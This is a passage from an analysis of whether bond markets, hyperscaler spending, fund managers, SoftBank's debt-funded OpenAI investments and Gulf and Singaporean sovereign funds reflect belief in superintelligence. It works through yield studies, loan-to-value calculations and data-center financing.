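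The pattern is stronger for releases that looked like good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and random dates matched that result less than 1% of the time in the shorter window. Yields barely changed around the other 13. Dropping any one release made little difference. Andrews and Farboodi had also found that yields fell in an earlier version that covered only 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 releases confirmed the pattern.

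However, long windows can pick up unrelated news, and these windows often overlap because more than half of the releases came in 2025. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses windows of only three days to study why the US natural rate of interest has risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed.

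That rise does not appear to come from investors starting to believe in explosive growth, although it is about as large as the one that a 10% chance of such growth produced in the illustration above. Around the dates of 26 AI releases, each of Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. The method could miss beliefs that spread slowly between releases, but most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, when few investors were thinking about superintelligence.

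### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Taken literally, the simplest theory implies that each release made investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. They found these numbers surprisingly large and looked for other explanations.

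Ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so a smaller chance of an extreme outcome cannot fully explain the rise in bond prices. That would have raised both prices by the same proportion, since neither kind of bond is worth anything to its owner after such an outcome.

Another possibility is that the people who set bond prices expect to lose from AI while others gain. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modeled an economy in which AI automates most work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, the gains go mainly to owners of risky assets, while people who depend on wages want safe savings. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, since in his earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under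 Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expectations about AI raised interest rates.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or rent out, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This may be because investors expect closed models to concentrate wealth and open ones to spread it, but the study covers only a small number of releases.

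In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron point to the government's finances instead. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. On that view, investors could expect slightly more growth after an AI release and still accept a lower yield.

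Two findings suggest that safer public finances don't fully explain the fall in yields. The price of insurance against a US government default did not fall consistently around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. Safer public finances should also reduce the part of the yield that compensates investors for risk, but Christensen and Rudebusch found that expected real rates fell after they removed that part.

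Some bond investors think AI could raise long-run growth and still lower interest rates for years. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that this could happen because AI would increase demand for safe assets and improve public finances. PIMCO manages bonds, so it benefits when others agree. But its view makes it hard to treat low interest rates as proof that investors dismiss transformative AI.

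### What companies' spending implies

Executives who approve data centers may not share bond investors' beliefs. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates from the five hyperscalers' spending that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before for the investment planned through 2027 to break even.

That is a large jump, but on its own it would add only about 5 percentage points to US economic output by 2030. The companies could therefore spend this much without believing in superintelligence. Wachter and Wachter get far larger effects, up to 58 points by 2030, only by adding more jumps of the same size, based on industry forecasts. Even then, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the uncertainty makes people want safe savings.

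The calculation assumes that executives invest only when they expect at least to break even. If they are spending because they fear falling behind, or if they overestimate demand, the calculation overstates what AI will do.

### Fund managers who doubt the spending but own the shares

Professional investors have become more skeptical of this spending. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers for November 2025, those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought the opposite by 20 percentage points, the first time since 2005 that they had been the larger group (Fi-Desk, *Investor wariness over AI stocks balloons*). By February 2026, the share who saw overinvestment had reached a record of nearly a third of the 190 managers surveyed, who managed $512 billion between them (Cingari, 2026, *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey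 Shows*). The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that hyperscalers were paying the highest premium over government borrowing rates in three years.

Yet the same managers were more optimistic in February than at any time since June 2021, judging by their cash, shareholdings and growth forecasts (Baxter, 2026, *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns*). They were still bullish in June, although they had raised their cash from 3.9% to 4.1% of their portfolios and held fewer shares than in May (Baxter, 2026, *Why fund managers are still bullish*).

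Managers may hold shares they consider risky because they fear losing clients or hope to resell at a profit. The survey question is also about how much companies spend, so the answers don't distinguish people who doubt superintelligence from those who expect it but think too many companies are pursuing it.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund of about $2.2 trillion, tests the portfolio against imagined crises because future ones may not resemble the past. In its "AI correction" scenario, the spending boom fails to make the economy more productive. Shares fall 53%, bonds gain 10%, and the fund loses 35% of its value, according to Benzinga's *Norway's $2.2T Sovereign Fund Models 'AI Correction' Crashing Nvidia, Broadcom*. That would be about $770 billion. DW quoted a much lower figure of around 18% in August 2026, but the 35% is consistent with the share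 and bond figures. A fund with 71% of its money in shares and the rest in bonds, close to the Norwegian fund's actual mix, would lose about 35% in this scenario.

The scenario is a warning, not a forecast. In an even worse scenario, where the world divides into hostile trading blocs, the fund would lose 37%, according to *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation*. The fund also has little freedom to act on its worries. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said it lacks the "risk budget" for a large move of its own and that any change would have to come through its mandate, IPE reported. The fund owns a great deal of AI stock because its rules require it to own a broad share of the market, which is not one of the four reasons in the table.

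### Why forecasts and share prices moved apart in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

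Some experts shortened their timelines based mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speedup. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that other experts also shortened their timelines, though many remained skeptical.

AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but not necessarily because investors had considered and rejected the new forecasts. Share prices also depend on borrowing costs and on which companies will earn the profits, and faster progress can make existing chips obsolete. An investor who accepted the forecasts might even have sold, because Lifland and colleagues called for developers to pause or slow down, which could reduce demand for data centers. Andrews and Farboodi had already found that neither Nvidia's shares nor the US stock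 market moved consistently around AI releases.

The gap also reflects who has money to invest. Forecasters can change their minds without buying or selling anything. Situational Awareness LP does trade on such a forecast, but the holdings it disclosed in June were worth less than 1% of the Norwegian fund and less than 3% of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026.

Falling prices further reduce believers' influence, because believers tend to own the shares that fall most. The believers in the earlier example could buy 25 data centers with the help of loans. If they lose half their money, they can buy only 12, even if they have become twice as confident that superintelligence is coming. The price then falls to what less convinced buyers will pay.

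## How SoftBank turns belief in superintelligence into borrowing and building

SoftBank began in 1981 as a software distributor and is now mainly an investment company. Its two most important holdings are Arm, a chip designer it controls, and OpenAI, of which it owns about 13%. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, predicted superintelligence before he invested in OpenAI, and the company has since borrowed tens of billions of dollars to act on that prediction.

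### Son's statements and SoftBank's money

In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (June 2024), Son predicted that AI ten thousand times more intelligent than humans would arrive in about ten years. He made creating it SoftBank's mission. SoftBank first invested in OpenAI three months later.

A year later, in a SoftBank Group letter to investors, Son wrote that he was "going all in". He declared for the first time that he wanted SoftBank to become the world's leading ASI platform provider, a company as central to superintelligence as Google or Apple is to today's digital economy. He expected a few such companies to generate at least 5% of global economic output, about ¥1,300 trillion ($9 trillion) a year, within ten years. By then SoftBank had promised OpenAI up to $32.2 billion, although $20 billion of it depended on OpenAI changing its corporate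 structure. That October SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

Son told shareholders in June 2026 that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI" (AsiaOne, *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*, 2026). The same day, he set a target of raising SoftBank's net asset value, the value of its holdings minus its net debt, from ¥74 trillion to ¥1,000 trillion by 2042 (Son, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, 2026). That requires growth of about 18% a year, compared with about 22% over the previous 16 years.

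Son sounded more worried in Kyoto that October. He said that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, and that countries would have to trust each other to control it (Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). In 2025 he had written that AI without empathy could pose significant risks, but that he did not believe AI was "that foolish".

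| Date | What Son said | Promised to OpenAI | Already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Superintelligence will arrive in about ten years | Nothing | Nothing |
| June 2025 | SoftBank will be the leading ASI platform | Up to $32.2 billion | About $9.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Talk of a bubble is blasphemy | $64.6 billion | $44.6 billion |
| October 2026 | Superintelligence could be very dangerous in the wrong hands | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |

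SoftBank made its last $10 billion payment the same month that Son gave his warning. The payment is consistent with the warning because, as explained earlier, the risk of catastrophe barely affects the financial case for investing.

Son passes the first two of the earlier tests of belief, but it is less clear whether the investment would make sense without superintelligence. SoftBank's stake implies that OpenAI is worth roughly $840 billion, about 17 times its yearly revenue. An investor who expected only very fast ordinary growth might pay that, but would have less reason to put so much into one company and borrow so much to do it.

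### How rising share prices let SoftBank borrow more

SoftBank limits its debt by capping its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026) puts the company's holdings at ¥48.3 trillion and its net debt at ¥8.2 trillion at the end of March 2026, for a net asset value (NAV) of ¥40.1 trillion and an LTV of 17%. The company's policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and never above 35%.

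The amount SoftBank can borrow before it reaches the normal ceiling is:

room to borrow = (0.25 × holdings − net debt) ÷ 0.75

The calculation divides by 0.75 because SoftBank spends the borrowed money on new assets, which also count as holdings. On the March figures, SoftBank had room to borrow about ¥5.2 trillion, or $32 billion at the exchange rate Son used in June. That was only slightly more than the $30 billion it had promised OpenAI the month before.

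Each extra yen of value lets SoftBank borrow another third of a yen. If its stakes in Arm and OpenAI together gain ¥3 trillion, NAV rises by ¥3 trillion, LTV falls to 16%, and SoftBank can borrow another ¥1 trillion. It can spend that on more OpenAI shares or on data centers, and if those gain value too, it can borrow again. Buying OpenAI shares may itself help raise their value, because OpenAI is not publicly traded and its valuation depends largely on what investors pay in funding rounds. SoftBank is one of the largest of those investors.

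This loop worked very quickly in the spring of 2026. By June 23, NAV had risen to ¥74 trillion. If net debt had stayed at its March level, LTV would have been about 10% and the room to borrow would have been ¥16.5 trillion, three times as much as in March. OpenAI contributed little to the rise in NAV, because Son's calculation updated only the exchange rate and the share prices of Arm, Intel, T-Mobile and SoftBank's telephone company. Arm was by far the largest of those four holdings, so most of the gain probably came from it.

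Stock market investors did not fully accept these values. SoftBank's own shares were worth ¥37 trillion in June, half of NAV. If its holdings had been worth only what that valuation implied, LTV would have been about 18% instead of 10%.

The loop also works in reverse, because a fall in the value of the holdings raises LTV. From the March figures, a 32% fall would raise LTV to 25%, and a fall of just over half would raise it to 35%. Arm and Vision Fund 2, the SoftBank fund that owns the OpenAI stake, made up about three quarters of the holdings, so disappointment about AI could cause a fall of that size.

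SoftBank's gain on OpenAI did not grow between March and September, so it stopped adding to SoftBank's room to borrow. In March, SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and valued its stake at $79.6 billion (Clavel (2026), in *Investing with Conviction to Lead the ASI Era*). At the end of September, it had invested $54.6 billion and valued the stake at $99.6 billion (Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral*). The gain was $45 billion on both dates, and the stake's value rose only by the $20 billion SoftBank had added. With October's payment, the stake comes to about $110 billion. If OpenAI lost half its value, SoftBank's holdings would shrink by $55 billion and its room to borrow by about $18 billion.

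### Which debts the ratio leaves out

SoftBank's definition of net debt excludes several kinds of borrowing. SoftBank Group's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026) explains that the debts of Arm, the telephone company and the Vision Funds do not count, because these businesses finance themselves. Project finance for data centers will not count either. Some hybrid bonds, which are partly like shares, count at half their value.

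SoftBank also leaves loans against its shares out of its LTV. It subtracts each such loan from both its debt and its holdings, which makes the ratio look lower. For example, a company with holdings of 100 and debts of 25 has an LTV of 25%. If 15 of the debt is a loan against shares, SoftBank's method gives 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%.

Borrowing against shares can limit SoftBank's loss to the value of those shares, provided the lender can take nothing else. If the parent company guarantees the loan, the lender can also claim other assets. Even without a guarantee, SoftBank might repay a loan to avoid losing shares in Arm, which is central to its plans.

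### How SoftBank borrowed to buy OpenAI shares

SoftBank often funds a purchase with a bridge loan, a short-term loan from banks, and later repays it by selling bonds or assets or taking out longer loans. In the year to March 2026, SoftBank Group invested $44 billion. It arranged $15 billion of bridge loans and raised another $49.6 billion from bonds and asset sales.

In March 2026, SoftBank arranged its next, much bigger bridge loan, borrowing up to $40 billion for a year without collateral, mainly to pay for the additional $30 billion of OpenAI shares. It paid OpenAI $10 billion in each of April, July and October.

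SoftBank then had to replace the bridge loan before March 2027. In early September, about 20 banks agreed to lend it $11.87 billion for two years, and SoftBank announced it would repay the last $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on September 15 (Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026)). By then it had raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans that year. Later in September, it completed the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record, which paid for the final $10 billion of OpenAI shares. High-yield, or junk, bonds pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower more likely to default.

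The lenders' doubts are clearest in SoftBank's attempt to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. When SoftBank proposed the loan in the spring, several lenders were reluctant to accept shares that are hard to value. SoftBank cut its request to as little as $6 billion in May, and the talks stalled. In July, it again asked for $10 billion and offered to guarantee the debt itself, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). The guarantee meant that banks that could not agree on OpenAI's value could rely on SoftBank's other assets.

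SoftBank eventually got the $10 billion loan. Singh reports that the collateral is a cash account, not the OpenAI shares. But if the shares lose enough value, SoftBank must add cash or repay the loan. A large enough fall in OpenAI's value would therefore raise SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio and reduce its cash at the same time.

### Stargate and the Ohio campus

SoftBank is also building data centers for OpenAI. In January 2025, the two companies and other partners announced Stargate, which aimed to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. OpenAI named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, as the first equity investors. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The target was far more than SoftBank could supply, since its entire net asset value two months later was ¥25.7 trillion, or less than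 $180 billion (SoftBank Group, 2025).

A SoftBank subsidiary is constructing buildings with power and network connections for a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County, Texas. In May 2026, SoftBank announced plans to invest up to €75 billion in 5 gigawatts of data centers in France.

The largest project is in Piketon, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. In March 2026, SoftBank and the US government announced plans to build 10 gigawatts of data centers and 10 gigawatts of power plants there. Most of the power plants fall under a $550 billion investment agreement between Japan and the United States. In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will build, own and run the data centers. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, gives the size of the lease as 10 gigawatts, while Singh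 gives it as 8.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, 8 gigawatts would cost about $350 billion, including the computers. SoftBank's net asset value was about $250 billion in March. The buildings and their equipment alone would cost about $112 billion. If lenders supplied 80% of that, SB Energy and its partners would still need about $22 billion of equity, before paying for any power plants or computers.

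SoftBank plans to use project finance, which its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, says limits its risk, in principle, to the equity it puts in. But lenders then depend on 20 years of rent from OpenAI, a much weaker tenant than Meta or Microsoft, so Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of the deal. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts and that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia will also be the only chip supplier, according to *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala). It therefore has a reason to take a risk that banks might refuse. Lenders to the later phases may have to rely on OpenAI alone.

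Much of the Ohio campus is still a plan. Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, describes six years of construction. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for up to 17 buildings and asked for public comments before finalizing the agreement. SB Energy would pay local bodies $1.5 billion in return for a 15-year exemption from property tax on each building. Only $120 million of that would be due regardless of how many buildings operate, and the rest would depend on each building going into service, so the terms leave SB Energy free to build less than it has announced.

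### The power equipment SoftBank bought too quickly

On November 10, SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion, or $7 billion, for the three months to September. It had made a profit of ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier, according to Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*. Lower valuations of companies such as the online retailer Coupang contributed to the loss.

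The loss also included $3.7 billion for changes to power equipment orders for US data centers. Goto said that SoftBank had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reconsider whether it had bought the right things. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank had reserved far more power plant turbines than it could use.

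Someone who expects superintelligence soon may prefer paying for too many turbines to delaying a data center. But any developer with a large campus to power might have feared the same shortage and rushed to buy scarce equipment, even without believing in superintelligence.

SoftBank's $3.7 billion charge also shows a limit to the protection project finance gives. A developer often has to order equipment before lenders commit to a project, and it bears the loss if the plans change. The charge was more than a third of SoftBank's latest installment to OpenAI, and SoftBank got no working data centers for it.

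### Whether SoftBank's discipline will hold

Goto argues that although SoftBank cannot control the value of its holdings, it can control its LTV by stopping investment, selling assets or raising money in other ways. The record supports him so far. In the five years to March 2026, quarter-end LTV never exceeded 21.6%. SoftBank also planned to repay the $40 billion bridge loan six months early. Its second rule is to hold enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments.

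How convincing this is depends on how much of its OpenAI investment SoftBank funds with debt that counts. The table compares the March figures with a case where SoftBank borrows another $30 billion to buy OpenAI shares and nothing else changes.

| | March 2026 | With another $30 billion of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | ¥48.3 trillion | ¥53.1 trillion |
| Net debt | ¥8.2 trillion | ¥13.0 trillion |
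| LTV | 17% | 25% |
| LTV if holdings fall 40% | 28% | 41% |
| Sales needed to return to 25% | ¥1.3 trillion | ¥6.8 trillion |

In March, SoftBank could have returned to its normal limit after a 40% fall by selling a small part of its remaining holdings. With the extra debt, it would have to sell about $42 billion of holdings, more than a fifth of what remained, while prices were low. The second column does not show SoftBank's actual position in September, because the value of its holdings had changed and some of its new borrowing counts only partly or not at all toward the limit. But the comparison shows how quickly one large investment can reduce SoftBank's ability to withstand a fall in prices.

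Selling may also be harder than the ratio suggests. A large sale of Arm shares could push down their price, and the OpenAI stake has no public market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because the company was dealing with safety concerns, and SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the next trading day. As a minority shareholder, SoftBank has limited influence over such decisions. Its risk disclosures, which Envalith summarizes, include this limited influence and the possibility that refinancing will not go as planned.

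The rating agency S&P has been less confident than SoftBank, which calls an LTV under 25% very safe. S&P rates the company BB+, one step below investment grade. It raised its outlook from negative to stable in July 2026 (东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从"负面"调整为"稳定" 维持BB+信用评级* (2026)), before the record bond sale and the November loss.

A credit rating has to reflect whether a company will have cash when its debts fall due, which the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) does not measure. SoftBank's cash fell from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion between March and June, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. The whole group's finance costs for that quarter were ¥328 billion, double those of a year earlier. The broker XTB (2026) nevertheless argued in August that net asset value and LTV gave little support to claims of tension among lenders to AI companies.

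Faisal (2026), in *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls*, reports that insuring SoftBank's debt against default for five years cost about 5.85% of the insured amount per year on December 5, the most since August 2009. An insurer would break even at that price if the chance of default were about 10% a year and lenders lost 60% of their money in a default. Investors probably thought the chance was lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Still, the price was far above what a comfortable loan-to-value ratio would suggest.

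OpenAI's sales help explain the worry. At the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, barely higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its forecast for the quarter. If slow growth lowered OpenAI's valuation, SoftBank would be able to borrow less and might have to put up cash for the loan tied to OpenAI's shares. It could also struggle to finance the Ohio campus, because lenders would have more doubts about the tenant.

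Goto had already responded to falling share prices and rising borrowing costs by saying in November that this was not the time to invest aggressively. Analysts at Macquarie, an investment bank, thought that SoftBank's finances were still resilient, but that its many AI holdings made it more sensitive to the market's decline. Son had denied in June that AI was a bubble, and SoftBank's shares had since lost more than half their value.

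## Why sovereign funds buy into AI

SoftBank has to consider its lenders whenever it buys more of OpenAI. State-owned funds from the Gulf and Singapore, which face much less pressure from lenders, have also bought stakes in frontier AI developers. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 sovereign wealth funds holding just over $15 trillion. From July 2024 to December 2025, AI accounted for $118.5 billion, or 29%, of the value of the deals they joined.

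The funds paid much less than that, because IE University usually counts the full value of a deal even when a fund supplied only part of the money. The largest deal in its data is the $55 billion purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts, in which Saudi Arabia's fund reportedly put up about $20 billion.

### How a state's fund differs from a private investor

Many sovereign funds invest oil and gas income, and others invest government surpluses. Most have no clients who can withdraw money after a bad year, so falling prices rarely force them to sell. The CFA Institute describes sovereign funds and public pension funds as the dominant source of long-term capital for private equity, private credit, infrastructure and real estate. But the governments that own sovereign funds may still need cash. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, for example, owes dividends to its government.

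An investor who can wait may accept a lower return, which makes a data center worth more to that investor. The site in the earlier example costs 100 and is worth 80 in the ordinary future. Suppose the 80 is the value today of a single payment in ten years, for an investor who requires 8% a year. A fund that requires only 5.5% would value the same payment at 101, so it would buy the site even if it were certain that superintelligence would never arrive.

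Governments also want things that private investors don't, such as an industry to replace oil, a secure supply of chips, or influence in Washington. If a government considers those benefits worth 10 on top of the site's financial value, the break-even probability of superintelligence falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it considers them worth 20, the break-even probability falls to zero. Such benefits are hard to measure, so officials can use them to excuse a bad investment.

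Some AI investments diversify a sovereign fund away from oil better than others. Shares in an American developer may hold their value when oil income falls. A data center in the Gulf is a weaker hedge, because a regional war could damage it and disrupt oil exports at the same time.

Sovereign funds also tend to invest late in a company's growth. Of the 1,171 venture capital deals they joined between 2020 and 2025, 220 involved companies that are now private and worth more than $1 billion, but only 35 of those deals came before the company reached that value. They have backed 62% of the private companies worth more than $50 billion, compared with 7% of those worth $1 billion to $2 billion. An investor who foresaw superintelligence would have had good reason to buy earlier, when shares were cheaper. Many of these funds are too large to bother with small deals, which explains some of the delay.

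### MGX and its three rival developers

Abu Dhabi's MGX is the sovereign investor most committed to AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that officials conceived it in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT launched. It began work in March 2024. Its founding partners are Mubadala, which manages $385 billion, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother.

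MGX closed its first fund in mid-2026 with $49 billion of commitments, $4 billion more than its target. Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the money came from regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi can accept a lower return on its own money in exchange for influence in Washington, but a foreign pension fund gains nothing from that influence, so MGX has to offer it a competitive return.

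Outside investors in MGX may be paying for its access to deals as much as for its view of AI. An MGX executive spoke of "exquisite opportunities that most people can't access," and Semafor attributed that access partly to the fund's powerful leaders and its New York office.

The table lists funding rounds that MGX joined at the three frontier developers it has backed. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from IE University, and the 2026 figures from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

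| Date | Developer | Size of the whole round | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Participant |
| November 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Participant |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Participant |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |

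MGX also joined a 2025 round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025), and it owned part of Anthropic before February 2026. The four rounds of 2026 total $237 billion, nearly five times MGX's fund, so other investors must have supplied most of the money.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in the February round to $965 billion in the May round. In November, the company listed on Nasdaq, and MGX bought more shares. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the unrealized gain on its stake at about $20 billion, based on the November 19 closing price of $97.17. The stake must be worth more than the gain, so a 10% fall from that price would wipe out more than $2 billion. If the gain lasts, it should help MGX raise its next fund from outside investors, whatever they think about superintelligence.

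MGX's investment chief says its stakes in three AI developers are separate bets: OpenAI for consumers, Anthropic for businesses and xAI for robotics. An investor who expected one of the three to build superintelligence, but didn't know which, might buy the same stakes.

Some of MGX's other deals have little to do with superintelligence. It put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and joined the $2.1 billion venture that took over TikTok's American operations. IE University notes that few Gulf funds would have been acceptable to the US government as buyers of TikTok, so the deal is better evidence of MGX's political standing than of its beliefs about AI. MGX also invests in the American data center operator Aligned and, with the French AI developer Mistral, in a planned data center campus in France of up to 3 gigawatts.

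Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX said the May round would pay for more computing capacity and "continued investment in safety and interpretability research."

### How other Gulf and Singaporean funds invest

The research firm Global SWF (2026) found that Gulf sovereign funds committed $53.9 billion to 108 deals in the first half of 2026. Technology was the most popular sector. Even if all this money had gone to AI, it would have equaled only about 14% of hyperscalers' expected capital spending over half a year. But sovereign funds often supply equity, which lets a project borrow more. If owners pay 30% of a data center's cost, as in the earlier example, $1 billion of equity supports more than $3 billion of construction.

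Mubadala was the world's most active sovereign fund in that half year, investing $15.2 billion across all sectors. In 2025 it put $12.9 billion into AI and digital technology, compared with $6 billion from the Kuwait Investment Authority and $4 billion from the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*.

In 2025 QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round and a $20 billion data center partnership with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. These deals sound much larger than $4 billion, but other investors supplied most of the money in Anthropic's round, the partnership will probably spend its $20 billion over several years, and Global SWF may count some data centers as real estate. Estimates of sovereign spending based on announcements will therefore be far too high. QIA also joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February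 2026.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) focuses on investing at home. Of the 20 deals it made between July 2024 and December 2025, 11 were for Saudi projects or joint ventures. Its AI company, Humain, launched in May 2025 with partnerships worth about $10 billion each with Google Cloud and the chip designer AMD. Humain has also invested in xAI, but its main purpose is to build an AI industry in Saudi Arabia.

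Singapore has no oil, and its two funds invest more like ordinary asset managers. GIC joined 67 deals in the same eighteen months, in sectors from medical devices to electricity grids. Its AI investments include Anthropic and a $15 billion data center venture with the operator Equinix. Temasek joined 71 deals, half of them worth $170 million or less. It has backed the data company Databricks and the quantum computing company PsiQuantum, as well as makers of snacks and animal medicines.

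Sovereign funds joined most of the largest AI funding rounds, but that doesn't prove the rounds would have failed without them. IE University argues that the largest rounds no longer close without sovereign money, because private venture funds are too small to anchor them. But SoftBank alone has promised OpenAI more than MGX's whole fund, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its stock market listing.

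### Whether these funds need to believe in superintelligence

Sheikh Tahnoon's reported reasons for investing in AI are more ordinary than Son's. In February 2026, he cited "outsized revenue and productivity gains" in industries exposed to AI (Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026)). In 2025, he talked about productivity, quality of life, and building "intelligence hubs" in the UAE, the United States and Europe (Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025)). The "deep conviction" that MGX's board expressed in May 2026 was about "OpenAI's growth trajectory" (Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026)).

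None of these statements contains a prediction of superintelligence. But they are official summaries of board meetings, and a national security adviser who expected superintelligence might have reasons not to announce it. The funds' purchases are better evidence of whether they expect superintelligence.

These funds' investments don't require a view on superintelligence. The largest deal by PIF, Saudi Arabia's fund, was for a video game company, and a government that wants jobs and industry at home has reason to build Humain, PIF's AI company, even if AI progress slows. The venture between Singapore's GIC and the data center operator Equinix can succeed if its tenants pay their rent. Kuwait's fund joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a data center investment group led by the asset manager BlackRock.

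MGX's purchases are the hardest to explain without a belief in superintelligence, because the fund concentrates on AI and has bought at very high valuations. Even so, a buyer might have accepted Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May because it expected sales to keep growing quickly. At MGX's October board meeting, directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That growth and Abu Dhabi's strategic aims are enough to explain why MGX invested, though a belief in superintelligence might explain the amount.

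If this reading is right, forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive should affect sovereign funds' investments less than SoftBank's. Oil income, regional security and relations with the United States should matter more.

### The campuses planned in the Gulf

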